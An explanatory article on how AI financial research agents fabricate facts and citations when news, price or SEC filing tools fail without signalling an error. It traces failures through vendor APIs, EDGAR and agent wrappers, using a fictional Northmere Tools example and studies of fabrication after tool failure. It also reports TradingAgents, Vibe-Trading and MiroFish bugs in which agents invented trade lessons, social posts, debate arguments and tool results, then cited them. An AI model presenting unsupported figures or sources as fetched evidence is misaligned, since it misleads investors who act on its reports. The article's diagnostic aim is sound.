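# Hallucinated sourcing in AI financial analysis when news and filing tools fail silently

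## How a financial research agent obtains its facts

A financial research agent is a computer system that answers questions about investments. It looks up news, share prices and company filings, then writes a report with citations. It is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model's knowledge stops when its training ends, so other software has to fetch newer information, such as this morning's share price or last week's filing, and pass it to the model as text.

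Sometimes a fetch fails but the text that reaches the model still looks normal. The agent may then write a fluent report containing facts it never obtained. Fabrication is the general term for asserting a value or fact that no lookup supports. Hallucinated sourcing is a related citation fault, in which the report attributes a claim to a source that does not exist, that the agent never opened, or that does not support the claim.

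Investment banks have an obvious interest in such systems because they sell equity research, which is reports on listed companies that help clients decide where to invest. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from JPMorganChase, compared professional analysts with four commercial deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. The agents came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity and ran on models from 2025. They wrote reports on 25 large US companies in the weeks before quarterly results, when analysts publish their own previews. On a four-point quality scale, one firm's analysts averaged 2.84 and the best agent averaged 2.31. Private investors can subscribe to the same products.

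Academic groups have gone further and built agents that trade. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies up to September 2026. In 80 of them, the system issued orders or portfolio changes, which the researchers tested on past data, in simulation or in live markets. TradingAgents, which divides the work among agents in different roles, is a well-known example. Both works are good evidence that a large bank and many universities are testing such agents, but because they examine the systems rather than their customers, they provide little evidence of how many funds or private investors act on the output.

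### One question, three tool calls

Suppose an investor owns shares in Northmere Tools (ticker NMTL), a fictional maker of power tools. It is Monday, 2 November 2026, and the company will announce its third-quarter results on Thursday. The investor types, "Should we hold this company's shares before its results?"

The model cannot look anything up by itself. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. Instead, a developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. When the model needs data, it writes a tool call, a structured request to use one of them. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps:

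1. The developer's application sends the model the question and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the matching code, for example a news search.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model returns a final answer, or more tool calls.

An agent here is a language model that works through a task by repeating this loop. It might make three calls to answer the Northmere question. The replies below use JSON, a plain-text format with labelled fields.

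| Tool call | Text that comes back to the model |
|---|---|
| `get_news(ticker="NMTL", from="2026-10-01")` | `{"status":"ok", "count":1, "results":[{"title":"Northmere recalls cordless drill after battery fires", "published":"2026-10-21"}]}` |
| `get_price(ticker="NMTL")` | `{"status":"ok", "close":41.20, "currency":"USD", "date":"2026-10-30"}` |
| `get_filing(ticker="NMTL", form="10-Q")` | `{"status":"ok", "period_end":"2026-06-30", "filed":"2026-08-06", "text":"Net sales for the quarter were $212.4 million..."}` |

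The status in each reply shows whether the call succeeded, and the payload is the content, such as the headline, the price or the text of the filing. From these three payloads, the model can write a sensible answer, which is that the shares closed at $41.20 on Friday, sales in the last reported quarter were $212.4 million, and a recall in October may have added costs that no published accounts yet include.

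Code called a wrapper turns each data source's response into the text the model reads. Anthropic notes that its model Claude receives the tool's description and the returned result, but never the code that produced the result. OpenAI lets developers choose the format of that result, such as JSON, an error code or plain prose, and adds that "the model will interpret that string as needed." If a server times out and the wrapper leaves that out of the text, the model has no direct way to find out.

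### What the tools can fetch

For US companies the most authoritative facts come from filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The SEC's *Using EDGAR to Research Investments* introduces EDGAR, the free public database that holds them. Three forms matter most to an investor:

- **10-K**: the annual report, with audited financial statements, the main risks to the business and management's own discussion of the year.
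- **10-Q**: the shorter quarterly report, with unaudited statements. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, companies file it after the first, second and third quarters of their fiscal year; the 10-K follows the fourth.
- **8-K**: the current report, which companies file when something important happens, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a chief executive. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* gives the usual deadline as four business days after the event.

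Many companies also announce quarterly results in an 8-K with the press release attached, and the full statements follow in the 10-Q or 10-K. A filing is strong evidence of what a company reported and weaker evidence that the report is right. The chief executive and finance chief must certify the report, but the SEC does not vouch for its accuracy.

An agent usually gets these documents through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. The SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* describes a free service that returns JSON containing a company's filing history and figures extracted from its filings.

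On 2 November, Northmere's newest 10-Q describes a quarter that ended four months earlier. The agent has to get anything more recent from an 8-K or the news. A product recall may appear in an 8-K only under the form's optional heading for other events, so the news search could be the agent's only way to learn about the drill. This dependence on news may grow, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies replace their 10-Qs with a half-yearly Form 10-S, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). It was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it for overstating the benefits.

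News APIs differ in how much of an article they supply. FMP's *Stock News API* offers headlines, snippets, links and ticker symbols. In *Get Company News*, the data vendor ROIC.ai promises each article's full text, date and source. A third vendor, Massive, lists a link, an author and sometimes a description, and returns ten results by default. An agent that uses a headline-and-snippet service therefore has a working link to an article it has not read. It can still cite the article, and the citation will look the same as one from an agent that read the full text.

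### Two replies to the same call

Suppose the agent has made too many requests that morning, and the news service refuses to run its search for Northmere. The model might receive this:

`{"status":"error", "code":"too_many_requests", "message":"Rate limit exceeded. Search not run."}`

Or it might receive this:

`{"status":"ok", "count":0, "results":[]}`

The error message is a signalled failure because it marks the call as failed. The empty list is a silent failure because the call yielded no usable data but the reply does not mark it as failed. In both cases the October recall is missing from the model's input, but only the error message gives the model a reason to try again, use another source or warn the investor.

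*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between signalled and "unsignalled" failures. Its test of simulated business systems includes two signalled failures, a server error and a timeout. The other six return the status "ok": an empty result, a blacked-out value, corrupted characters, outdated information, a missing field, and a reply that breaks off before the value. Models fabricated answers far more often after the unsignalled failures.

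They define a failed payload relative to the question. For a query *q* and a payload *z*, V<sub>q</sub>(z) = 1 if *z* contains valid and usable data for *q*, and 0 otherwise. Friday's closing price is a valid payload for "What are the shares worth?" but not for "Why did they fall in October?" A status field records at best whether the request went through, so the model still has to judge whether the content answers the question.

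Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an optional error flag that a developer can attach to a tool result. Its worked example pairs the flag with a message that a weather service is unavailable. The result's content is also optional, so a reply with no data and no error flag is still correctly formed.

### "No news was found" and "the news search failed"

Now take a company that really did have a quiet October. The search runs properly, finds no articles and returns:

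`{"status":"ok", "count":0, "results":[]}`

This reply is identical to the one that hid Northmere's recall. The quiet company's list is empty because there was no news, or at least no press coverage, to return, while Northmere's was empty because of the news service itself. A model that reads only this text cannot tell the two cases apart, however capable it is.

An investor learns much more from a search that works and finds nothing than from one that fails. Suppose that one company in five has important news in the month before its results, and that a working search finds such news 95 times in 100 and otherwise returns nothing. After a genuine empty result, the chance that the company has important news falls from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 80. After a failed search it is still 1 in 5, because the search provided no information. An agent that writes "no significant news" in both cases reassures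 the second investor without evidence.

Sethi and colleagues count a response as fabrication when the model reads missing data as zero or "none". That rule suits their test because every question asks for a value the tool should have, such as an account balance, so an empty reply always means something went wrong. Responses about news are harder to judge because "none" is sometimes the right answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested these cases separately by answering the same call with misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. Partial data led to the most fabrication.

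An agent could more easily tell a real search from a failed one if the reply listed the dates and publications searched. A second news service might also find the recall. But the agent has little reason to make another call when the first one returned "ok".

### Four kinds of hallucinated sourcing

Once the model starts writing, missing data can lead to a bad citation in several ways. The examples below all come from an imagined report on Northmere.

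| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented source | The report cites a broker's note of 28 October that nobody wrote. |
| Real source, never opened | The report cites the August 10-Q for Northmere's debt, but the agent never downloaded the filing. |
| Opened source that does not support the claim | The agent read the 10-Q and cites it for sales growth of 9%, where the filing gives 2%. |
| True claim, wrong source | The report cites the August 10-Q for the drill recall, which happened in October. |

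These faults need different checks. A reader who searches for the broker's note will probably find that it does not exist. The unopened 10-Q is harder to catch, because the filing is real and the debt figure may be correct, either from the model's training data or by chance. The most reliable evidence in that case is a fetch log, the software's record of which addresses it requested, when, and what came back. The fault in the 9% growth figure shows up only when someone compares the sentence with the filing. The recall did happen, so an ordinary fact-check will not catch the faulty citation unless someone opens the cited document.

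Published measures do not always distinguish these faults. Haque and colleagues define their hallucination rate as the share of claims that do not appear in the cited sources, and they separately report the share that nobody can verify from outside. Under that definition, the false growth figure and the misplaced recall count as the same error, while a citation to the unopened 10-Q would count as sound if the debt figure happened to match.

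## How news services, websites and filing systems fail without reporting an error

A misleading reply often starts at the data source, before the agent's software processes it. Every response from a website or API carries a three-digit HTTP status code. Code 200 means the request succeeded, 403 that the server refused it, 429 that the user has sent too many requests, and 500 that something broke on the server. The content is in the body of the response, separate from the code, so a response with code 200 can contain a notice about usage limits, an empty list or a login form. Software that checks only the code will accept all three.

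### Limit notices inside successful responses

Data vendors limit how many requests a customer can make. Alpha Vantage's *Claim your Free API Key*, a page for new users of its share-price service, lists a free allowance of 25 requests a day. The allowance was once 500, according to Macroption's *Alpha Vantage API Request Limits*. An agent that makes three calls per company would use up the current allowance partway through its ninth company.

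When a user exceeds Alpha Vantage's daily request limit, the service replies with a notice instead of prices. In May 2025 a user of Portfolio Performance, a program for tracking investments, posted one of these replies in the forum thread *Alphavantage quote trouble*. It was a JSON object with a single field, "Information", which contained the daily limit and an advertisement for paid plans. No field marked the call as failed. The program rejected the reply for an "unexpected header" and not for an error code, which suggests that Alpha Vantage had sent the notice as a success. A model that received the full notice could probably infer what had happened, but simple code might not detect the failure. The Python example in Alpha Vantage's documentation prints whatever JSON arrives without checking it.

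News API, a search service for news articles, reports more clearly when a user exceeds its limits. It sends code 429, sets the status field to "error" and adds a short explanation such as `rateLimited` or `apiKeyExhausted`.

The free Python library yfinance, which downloads prices from Yahoo Finance, logs errors and carries on by default, according to yfinance's *PriceHistory class*, although developers can make it stop instead. In the forum thread *yfinance stopped working*, a user whose download failed got a printed error message and an empty table with its column headings intact. The library has had a specific error for rate limits since January 2025, according to the release notes on NewReleases. But the log is for whoever runs the program, and a model that receives only the table gets the headings Open, High, Low and Close with no rows underneath.

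The large AI companies' own web tools also report errors inside successful responses. When Claude's search tool hits a rate limit, the API "still returns a 200 (success) response", according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. The body contains an error object, with a code such as `too_many_requests`, in place of the list of results. A search that runs properly but matches nothing returns an empty list, so a developer can tell the two cases apart by reading the body. Failed searches still count towards any limit the developer has set on searches per turn, Anthropic notes, so repeated failures can use it up before any search succeeds.

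Google's URL context tool loads web pages for Gemini models and attaches a retrieval status to each address. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists the possible statuses as success, error, paywall, unsafe and unspecified. The code examples in Google Cloud's *URL context* print the answer first and the statuses separately. If an application displays only the answer, its user will not learn that a page failed to load.

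### Empty and incomplete lists

A search can also run without any error and still leave out important news. According to News API's *Pricing*, articles on the free plan arrive 24 hours late and go back only a month. If a request sets no dates, the search covers whatever period the plan allows, according to News API's *Everything /v2/everything*. At nine o'clock on Monday, 2 November, such a search on the free plan would miss a takeover bid for Northmere announced an hour earlier, as well as everything from September. If nothing else matched, the reply would be an empty list with the status "ok".

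Yahoo Finance has similar gaps. It keeps one-minute prices for only about a week, so a request for a year of them returns nothing, according to *Common issues* by Coupler.io, a company that moves data between services. A request for a ticker that changed after a merger may also return nothing.

Professional services have the same problem. In the thread *Eikon Python Data API migration to LSEG Data*, a customer of the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), one of the largest financial data vendors, reported requesting two days of trading data from April 2025 and receiving an empty table with no explanation, while the log showed code 200. Another customer, in *Historical news access using Refinitiv Data API*, got recent headlines but nothing for older dates. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often this happens.

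Incomplete lists are harder to notice than empty ones. In *API results return*, an LSEG user searched a full year of news about crude oil and received ten headlines. News API makes missing articles easier to spot because each reply gives the total number of matches, though it sends at most 100 articles at a time. Headliner's *Included APIs*, the documentation of a news-collecting program, describes a search of one outlet for one day that had 111 matches, of which the free plan would supply only the first 100. NewsCatcher, another news vendor, returns at most 10,000 articles and warns that a total of exactly 10,000 probably means there are more. It also returns the search settings as its system interpreted them, so a developer can catch a wrong date or a misspelt name.

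### Block pages, login walls and pages that need a browser

An agent that needs the full text of an article often has to get it from the publisher's website. News API's *How to get the full content for a news article* recommends this and includes a short program that downloads the page and extracts the text.

Many websites try to block automated programs. *Why was I blocked*, a help page from HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, lists automated tools and disabled JavaScript or cookies among the reasons for a block. Instead of the article, the blocked program receives a web page with instructions to enable cookies or wait for a check to finish. News API's example code does not test whether the text it extracts is an article, so it would pass these instructions on as one.

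AllMind AI, which sells AI-written research to institutional investors, has published what its system wrote after several such blocks. *Robinhood, Webull & Others Poised to Gain From SEC Move on Day Trading* has a headline about stockbrokers, but the text the system received was an anti-bot message. The summary correctly reports that there is no financial news to analyse, yet the analysis below it discusses the business of blocking bots, and the page recommends buying identity-security shares and betting against small advertising-technology companies. On another blocked page, the system also recognised the fault, but there it called the message "a source-access failure" and advised readers to find the original source.

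Login walls can be harder to recognise. A subscription site often shows the real headline and opening paragraph before it asks the reader to pay, so the extracted text looks like a short article. Google's tool has a separate status for paywalls, but a plain download does not.

Other pages arrive almost empty because the server sends only an outline and a script, which a browser must run to fetch the article. The software library in News API's example does not run scripts unless the developer turns that feature on, so the model may receive menu labels, the word "Loading" or nothing at all. Warning signs include very short text and text that never mentions the company named in the headline.

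### Truncated articles and price histories

News API limits the article text it returns to 200 characters, or about 35 words. The sample text in *JSON Response*, from the competing service GNews, breaks off mid-sentence and ends with "[1419 chars]". If that marker reaches the model, it shows that the text is incomplete. Suppose an article about Northmere's drill recall gives the expected cost in its sixth paragraph. An agent with only the first 35 words can cite the article for the recall, but any cost it attributes to the article is a guess.

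Price histories can be too short in the same way. By default, Alpha Vantage returns only the latest 100 data points, and the full daily history requires a paid plan. On 2 November, 100 daily prices go back only to June. An agent looking for Northmere's highest price of the past year would find the highest since June, even though every number in the reply would be correct. Checking the earliest date in the series would reveal the problem.

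Missing days are less visible because yfinance removes rows with missing values by default, leaving no blank row in the table. It can also repair known faults in Yahoo's data, such as prices that are wrong by a factor of 100, but only if the developer turns that option on.

### Old copies and undated stories

To save time and money, many services answer from a cache, a stored copy of an earlier response. Forex News API caches its general currency news for one hour by default. Mediastack's free plan delivers news 30 minutes late, according to its *3-Step Quickstart Guide*. These delays matter little to someone deciding whether to hold a share for a year, but they could matter on the morning a company reports its results. Alpha Vantage's intraday service returns historical prices unless the developer sets an option for live or 15-minute-delayed data.

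Google's URL context tool looks for a stored copy of a page first and fetches the live page only if it has none, according to *Native support for Gemini models*, a product update from the software company Orq.ai. Agent Ecosystem Testing, an independent project, used the tool to load the same YouTube address three times in March 2026. Every attempt returned "success", but the third produced about 22% more text than the first. The project suspected that the tool was switching between stored and live copies. Three attempts are too few to confirm that, but they show that the tool can report "success" for two different versions of a page.

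The date on a search result can also mislead. In Claude's search results the date field is `page_age`, which Anthropic defines as the time the site was last updated. If a publisher updated a page last week, a 2024 article on it about an earlier Northmere recall could carry an October 2026 date, and the agent might report the old recall as new. The agent can check the publication date printed with the article. If there is none, it cannot safely call the story recent.

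### Stories about another company

Tiingo's *Financial News API for Stocks, ETFs, FX, and Cryptocurrencies* describes a system that matches stories to companies by looking for company names, slang and products. This finds articles that a ticker search would miss, but it could also label a story about a hardware chain with NMTL because the chain sells Northmere's drills. An agent might then report the chain's falling sales as Northmere's.

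A format check cannot catch a reply that answers a different question from the one asked. *The Tool Result Validation Gap*, a tianpan.co blog post on agent software, ranks such replies as the most dangerous kind because their data are fresh and well formed. The best way to detect the mistake is to check which company is named in the sentence that contains the figure.

### Access limits on EDGAR

The SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data* sets two main conditions for automated downloads. A user may send at most 10 requests per second, and the software must identify itself in each request's user agent, a line that should contain a company name and contact email address. The limit applies to the total from all of a user's machines, according to the SEC's *Developer Resources*, so an agent service with many customers could exceed it even if each customer made few requests.

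A request with an empty or generic user agent gets code 403, according to orthogonal.info's *Reverse-Engineering SEC EDGAR’s Full-Text Search API (efts.sec.gov)*, a developer's guide. A user who sends too many requests receives a web page, the SEC's *Request Rate Threshold Exceeded*, which explains that access will be limited for 10 minutes. The Chinese finance portal 10jqka has stored a copy of this page as the text of a document, below a link to a Chinese version. If an agent's filing tool made the same mistake, the model might receive:

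`{"status":"ok", "form":"10-Q", "text":"You've Exceeded the SEC's Traffic Limit..."}`

Here the text shows that the request failed, although the status does not. An agent that retries immediately may make things worse, because continued excess requests extend the block.

### The wrong document from EDGAR

A filing usually consists of several documents. EDGAR gives each filing a unique accession number and a directory that holds everything the company submitted. The directory for Northmere's August 10-Q would contain the report and exhibits such as the executives' certifications. An index page lists these documents and shows the company's name and the form type, so an AI model can mistake it for the filing, but it contains no sales figures.

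When a company announces results in an 8-K, the main document is often only a brief notice, and the figures are in the attached press release, which counts as an exhibit. An agent that always opens the main document will miss the figures, and picking an exhibit at random may turn up a contract instead. Arkolith's *SEC EDGAR API Guide* advises developers to take the main document's name from the SEC's data and to read the directory's file list instead of guessing.

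A filing can also be out of date. When a company corrects a 10-Q, it files an amendment called a 10-Q/A, and the original normally stays on EDGAR. A search for form "10-Q" alone may therefore return the original figures without the correction. SEC staff also sometimes remove a filing, for example because the company submitted it under the wrong name. The SEC warns that its daily indexes do not reflect removals made on later days, and that it rebuilds the full indexes only once a week. An agent that works from a saved index may therefore look for a filing that no longer exists.

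New filings can also appear late, because some submissions that begin after 5:30 p.m. Eastern Time become public on the next business day. If Northmere filed its third-quarter report on Thursday evening, a tool that fetches "the latest 10-Q" that night could return the August report with the status "ok". The report's period-end date would reveal the mistake.

Finally, the agent may open the wrong company's filing. The SEC publishes a file that matches tickers to companies but does not guarantee its accuracy. Orthogonal.info found that EDGAR's text search looks for any of the words in a phrase without quotation marks, so a search for Northmere Tools could return filings that contain "tools" but not "Northmere". It is safer to identify a company by its central index key (CIK), a permanent number that EDGAR assigns to each filer, than by its name.

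### The wrong passage from a filing

Many financial agents read only parts of filings. A retrieval program splits the filings into passages, ranks them by how well they match the question, and gives the model the top few. It nearly always returns something, so when it fails, the model receives genuine SEC text that does not contain the answer, and no error message.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, measured the damage. They split 2,472 filings from 43 companies into 15,311 passages and prepared 7,500 questions. A third of the questions concerned a single passage, a third compared companies, and a third followed one company over several years. The researchers first gave 17 models the correct passages. They then tested four models on 500 questions of each type, using the five passages that a retrieval program had ranked highest. A panel of three language models graded the answers.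 OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best retrieval scores:

| Type of question | GPT-5 with the correct passages | GPT-5 with retrieved passages (best method) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single passage | 42.96% | 26.20% | 92.40% |
| Comparison of companies | 43.64% | 10.80% | 82.68% |
| One company over several years | 43.52% | 18.80% | 85.88% |

The two GPT-5 columns are not fully comparable because GPT-5 could also search the web in the first test, and the second test left out multi-passage questions that needed more than five passages. However, the other models also did worse with retrieved text. Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, had the highest score on single-passage questions when given the correct text (57.48%), but scored at most 10.80% with retrieved passages.

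Most of the loss came from retrieval. Jiang and colleagues report that in 75.44% of company comparisons, retrieval returned none of the necessary passages. In 57.6% of questions about several companies, the program missed at least one company. A model then has to compare Northmere with a competitor after reading about only one of the two.

Searches also had trouble with questions about several years, because annual reports repeat much of their wording and similar paragraphs from other years sometimes ranked above the right one. A keyword search found evidence from the correct year 94.3% of the time, against 74.7% for a search based on meaning, but the meaning-based search was better at finding several companies at once.

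These tests used one round of retrieval and models from 2025 or earlier. A current agent can search again or open a particular filing directly, and would probably do better.

### Signs and checks

The reply itself often contains a clue, provided that someone, or some program, looks for it.

| Failure | Visible sign | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Limit notice sent as a success | A message where prices or articles should be | Require a price and a date |
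| Empty list | No results | Run the same search for a company that is always in the news |
| Incomplete list | A round number of results, such as 10 or 100 | Compare it with the total number of matches |
| Block page or login wall | Mentions of cookies, robots or subscriptions | Look for the headline's main words in the text |
| Page that needs a browser | Menu labels, "Loading" or very little text | Set a minimum length, then try a real browser |
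| Truncated article or price history | A broken sentence, or a first date that is too recent | Compare the length or dates with the request |
| Old cached copy | An old date, or none | Fetch a live copy |
| Undated story | No publication date | Find the date in the article, or do not call it recent |
| Wrong company or period | Another name, CIK or period-end date | Match each one to the question |
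| Index page or wrong exhibit | A list of links, or no financial statements | Check the document type in the filing's directory |
| Superseded filing | A later form ending in "/A" | Search for amendments |

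## How the agent's own software hides a failed request

Even when a data source reports a failure clearly, the investor may never learn of it. The agent's software calls the tools, chooses the vendors, turns replies into text and assembles the report, and it can lose an error at any of these steps. The causes are mostly ordinary programming mistakes. *LogicHunter* (2026), a paper on testing agent frameworks (ready-made code for building agents), notes that framework bugs fall into familiar types, such as faulty error handling, and can spread to applications built on the frameworks.

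### Errors returned as ordinary text

When a download fails, a Python program normally raises an exception, a signal that stops the program unless other code catches it. Developers catch exceptions so that one failed search does not end the whole run. A simplified news wrapper might look like this:

```python
def get_news(ticker):
    try:
        return download_news(ticker)
    except Exception as problem:
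        log.debug(problem)
        return f"Could not get news for {ticker}: {problem}"
```

If the download works, the function returns the news. If it times out, the function returns a sentence about the timeout. Both results are plain text, so the rest of the software may treat them alike. Code that tries a second news service only after an exception will not do so, because the wrapper has already caught the exception. Another layer may then add a status, and the model receives:

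`{"status":"ok", "text":"Could not get news for NMTL: connection timed out"}`

The log may not show the failure either. By default, Python records only warnings and more serious messages. A failure logged at debug level, the lowest of Python's standard severity levels, won't appear unless whoever runs the agent has turned on detailed logging.

*News*, a documentation page for a modified copy of the trading framework TradingAgents, shows a function that catches every exception, logs it at debug level and returns an error message as text. The model at least receives the word "error" and can act on it. If the function returned "No news found" instead, the model could not detect the failure. None of the nine frameworks that Sethi and colleagues audited includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

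A wrapper can also tell the model that a request failed without telling it why. *The "LLM-as-Analyst" Trap*, a post on the blog Applied Ingenuity, describes a small agent with a database of share prices. While another program had the database locked, the developer asked the agent which of the "FANG" technology stocks had gained most in 2024. The wrapper showed the developer the full error but gave the model only "Failed to calculate returns". After several attempts, the model answered anyway, putting Meta up about 30%, Amazon up about 10% and Netflix down about 5%. Netflix shares had risen by more than 80% that year.

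The model had detected that the calculation failed, so the wrapper was only partly to blame. But the message "the database is locked, try again later" would have given the model accurate, useful information to report.

### Failures lost between agents

TradingAgents passes work down a chain of agents. Four analysts cover the market, sentiment, news and company fundamentals. Two researchers argue for and against buying, a trader proposes a transaction, three more agents debate the risks, and a portfolio manager decides. Suppose the news analyst receives the timeout message above and writes, "There was little news about Northmere in October." An agent further down the chain that reads only this report cannot tell that the request timed out.

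An agent working alone can lose a warning too, because its software may shorten a long conversation to fit the model's limits. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 255 bugs that arise between a model and the surrounding software. In one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had edited several files when its software replaced the conversation with a summary that omitted the edits. The agent then wrote a new plan as if it had just started. A summary could also omit a note that the Northmere news search had failed.

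Vibe-Trading, an open-source trading agent from the University of Hong Kong, accepted replies from worker agents as complete even when they had been cut off at the length limit. A chat request that timed out could also return an earlier answer. HKUDS's *Vibe-Trading* (2026), the project's page, lists November 2026 repairs for both faults. The second would have been hard to notice, since the earlier answer might have been sound when the agent first gave it.

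### Switching vendors without notice

Many agents turn to a second data vendor when the first one fails. TradingAgents gained such fallbacks in February 2026 so that "a single vendor outage does not stop the pipeline", according to the *Changelog* (2026) of its developer, Tauric Research. Fallbacks are sensible, but they can hide a failure that the first vendor reported. Suppose the first news service refuses the Northmere search because of a usage limit. The software then asks a second service, which hardly covers small companies and returns an empty list with the status "ok". If the software passes on only the second reply, the model gets no sign that the first search failed.

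A fallback can also produce a false citation even if the model makes no mistake. Tauric Research describes a default setup that takes share prices from yfinance, and fundamentals and news from Alpha Vantage. Suppose the model's instructions list these sources, but Alpha Vantage is unavailable and the software gets Northmere's sales from Yahoo instead. The report may then credit the sales figure to Alpha Vantage. The figure may be right, but a reader trying to check it will look in the wrong source.

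Vendors also prepare their data differently. After a two-for-one share split, one vendor may halve earlier prices to keep the series comparable, while another leaves them unchanged. If an agent combines the unadjusted older prices with newer prices from the other vendor, the shares appear to have lost half their value on the day of the split.

The software sometimes calls backup vendors it does not need. TradingAgents, for example, tried all the vendors the user had chosen and then called its backups even if none had failed. In November 2025, the developer kaushik-yadav (2025) proposed calling a backup only if a chosen vendor failed.

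Vibe-Trading labels its data instead. For US shares it tries Yahoo first and then Stooq and Sina, and since mid-November 2026 its replies have included the data's source, currency, price adjustment, coverage and freshness. HKUDS says that if the user specifies a local file, the software never replaces it with data from the internet. A model that receives these labels can cite the right vendor, but it may still omit the change of vendor from its report.

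### Missing values replaced by zero

Some code replaces missing data with a number because later calculations need one. If a program cannot find Northmere's debt in a filing and records zero, the company looks debt-free. The error is harder to see in an average. Suppose three services score the news about Northmere from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), where 0 is neutral. Two return −0.6 and the third fails. If the program records the failure as 0, the average is −0.4, so the news looks less bad than either working service rated it.

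Vibe-Trading made a similar mistake in its reports on users' own trading, which showed zero for profits and losses it had not measured. Since 16 November 2026 it has marked them as unavailable, including in saved web pages and PDFs. A week earlier, the project had fixed another unsafe default. Its software for testing strategies on past prices had applied the rules for mainland Chinese shares to codes it did not recognise, such as 7203.T, Toyota's ticker in Tokyo. The software now rejects such codes before fetching any data.

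*Vibe-Trading*, the project's technical report (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026), turns this into a general rule that information a source does not provide stays missing. If a source of portfolio holdings fails to refresh, the software marks it as an error and leaves it out of the total. The user still has to see that mark, because a total that omits a brokerage account is too low and, without the mark, looks complete.

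### Tool descriptions that do not match the tool

A model's only information about a tool is its description, so a wrong description leads to wrong calls. TradingAgents' instructions for the news analyst described `get_news` as a search for any text, but the function expected a ticker. In its notes for the July 2026 release, *TradingAgents v0.3.1*, Tauric Research says the model "hallucinated free-text query calls", though it was following its instructions. The fix changed the instructions to match the function.

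For Northmere, the model might have written `get_news(query="Northmere drill recall")`. A strict function would reject this call. A lenient one might treat the whole phrase as a ticker, find no such company and return an empty list. The investor would then read that there was no news of a recall, although the agent had never searched for Northmere's ticker.

### The TradingAgents repairs of 2026

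Tauric Research offers TradingAgents for research, not as investment advice. The TradingAgents release notes are one of the more detailed public records of how a financial agent's software goes wrong. Most entries are a sentence or two long, and they give no count of the reports each fault affected.

The first major repair of this kind came in April with TradingAgents v0.2.4. Until then, agents could consult a memory of past decisions, but when it was empty they made up lessons from trades that had never happened, probably because their prompts still included a request for lessons. Tauric Research replaced the memory with a log of decisions and their outcomes. Only the portfolio manager agent reads the log, and only if it has entries. According to the Tauric Research changelog, this makes the fault "structurally impossible".

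That removes the empty slot, but it doesn't guarantee that the lessons in the log are sound, because each one includes a written reflection on the result. The log also needed a correction in August because, when users tested the agent on past dates, the log could supply lessons from trades whose outcomes weren't yet known on those dates.

Until v0.2.5 in May, the social-media analyst could invent posts, which Tauric Research's *TradingAgents v0.2.5* attributes to "prompt pressure". That version gives the analyst real data from Yahoo News, the investor network StockTwits and the discussion site Reddit before it writes anything. The software now always requests the data, but the requests can still fail. Two months later, v0.3.1 corrected the symbols for cryptocurrencies. StockTwits lists bitcoin as BTC.X, and a request for Yahoo's symbol, BTC-USD, had produced a "not found" error.

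The same July release repaired a date filter. To test an agent on a past date, the software must remove everything published later. The filter for company reports from Alpha Vantage worked only on a dictionary, Python's structure for labelled data, but the reports arrived as a string of text. In simplified form:

```python
if isinstance(reports, dict):
    reports = remove_later_reports(reports, test_date)
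return reports
```

When given a string, the program skips the second line and returns everything without an error. An agent tested on 1 March 2024 could therefore read results that a company published in May. Its recommendations might look excellent in the test because it had seen future results, which nobody trading today can do. The filter has worked on these reports since v0.3.1.

Version 0.4.0, released in late August, changed how the software reads the final decision. The portfolio manager writes its decision as text, and a program extracts one of five ratings: Buy, Overweight, Hold, Underweight or Sell. Before this release, the program reported Hold if it could not read the rating. In that case, the investor who asked whether to hold Northmere would have received an answer that no agent had given. According to Tauric Research's *TradingAgents v0.4.0*, an unreadable rating now produces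 REVIEW, which a trading program cannot mistake for a recommendation.

The same release stopped the first speaker in a debate from inventing and responding to an argument from an opponent who had not yet spoken. As with the empty memory, the agent had been making up missing input.

Smaller repairs over the year concerned data that never reached the right agent:

| Release | Fault before the repair | Behaviour after the repair |
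|---|---|---|
| v0.2.1 (March) | The risk manager read the wrong source for the report on company fundamentals | It reads the correct report |
| v0.2.3 (March) | News requests to Yahoo did not follow the same retry rules as price requests | Both wait and try again |
| v0.4.0 (August) | The latest day's prices disappeared if the closing price was missing | The software keeps that day |
| v0.4.0 (August) | The trader did not receive the technical report on price movements | The trader receives it |

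### Tool results that the model writes itself

In many agents, the model's tool requests and the software's results form one continuous text. The natural continuation of a request is a result, so the model may write the result itself unless the software stops it in time.

MiroFish, an open-source forecasting program, had this fault in the version current in April 2026, according to a user's bug report. The program ran the real tool as well, but it kept the invented result:

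1. The model wrote a tool request, followed by a made-up result in the same response.
2. The software found the request and ran the tool.
3. It saved the model's whole response, including the made-up result, in the conversation.
4. It added the real result below.
5. The model read both and cited the made-up one in its report.

One test report quoted social-media accounts that were not in the program's data and listed 312 likes and 87 reposts for one of the posts. A fund using such an agent could receive a genuine article about Northmere's recall and still read a report about an invented supply contract.

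The user proposed telling the model not to write results, and deleting any it writes anyway before saving its response. Deletion is the stronger measure because it works even when the model ignores the instruction. Developers can also set a stop sequence, a piece of text at which the model must stop writing, to end the response before the result.

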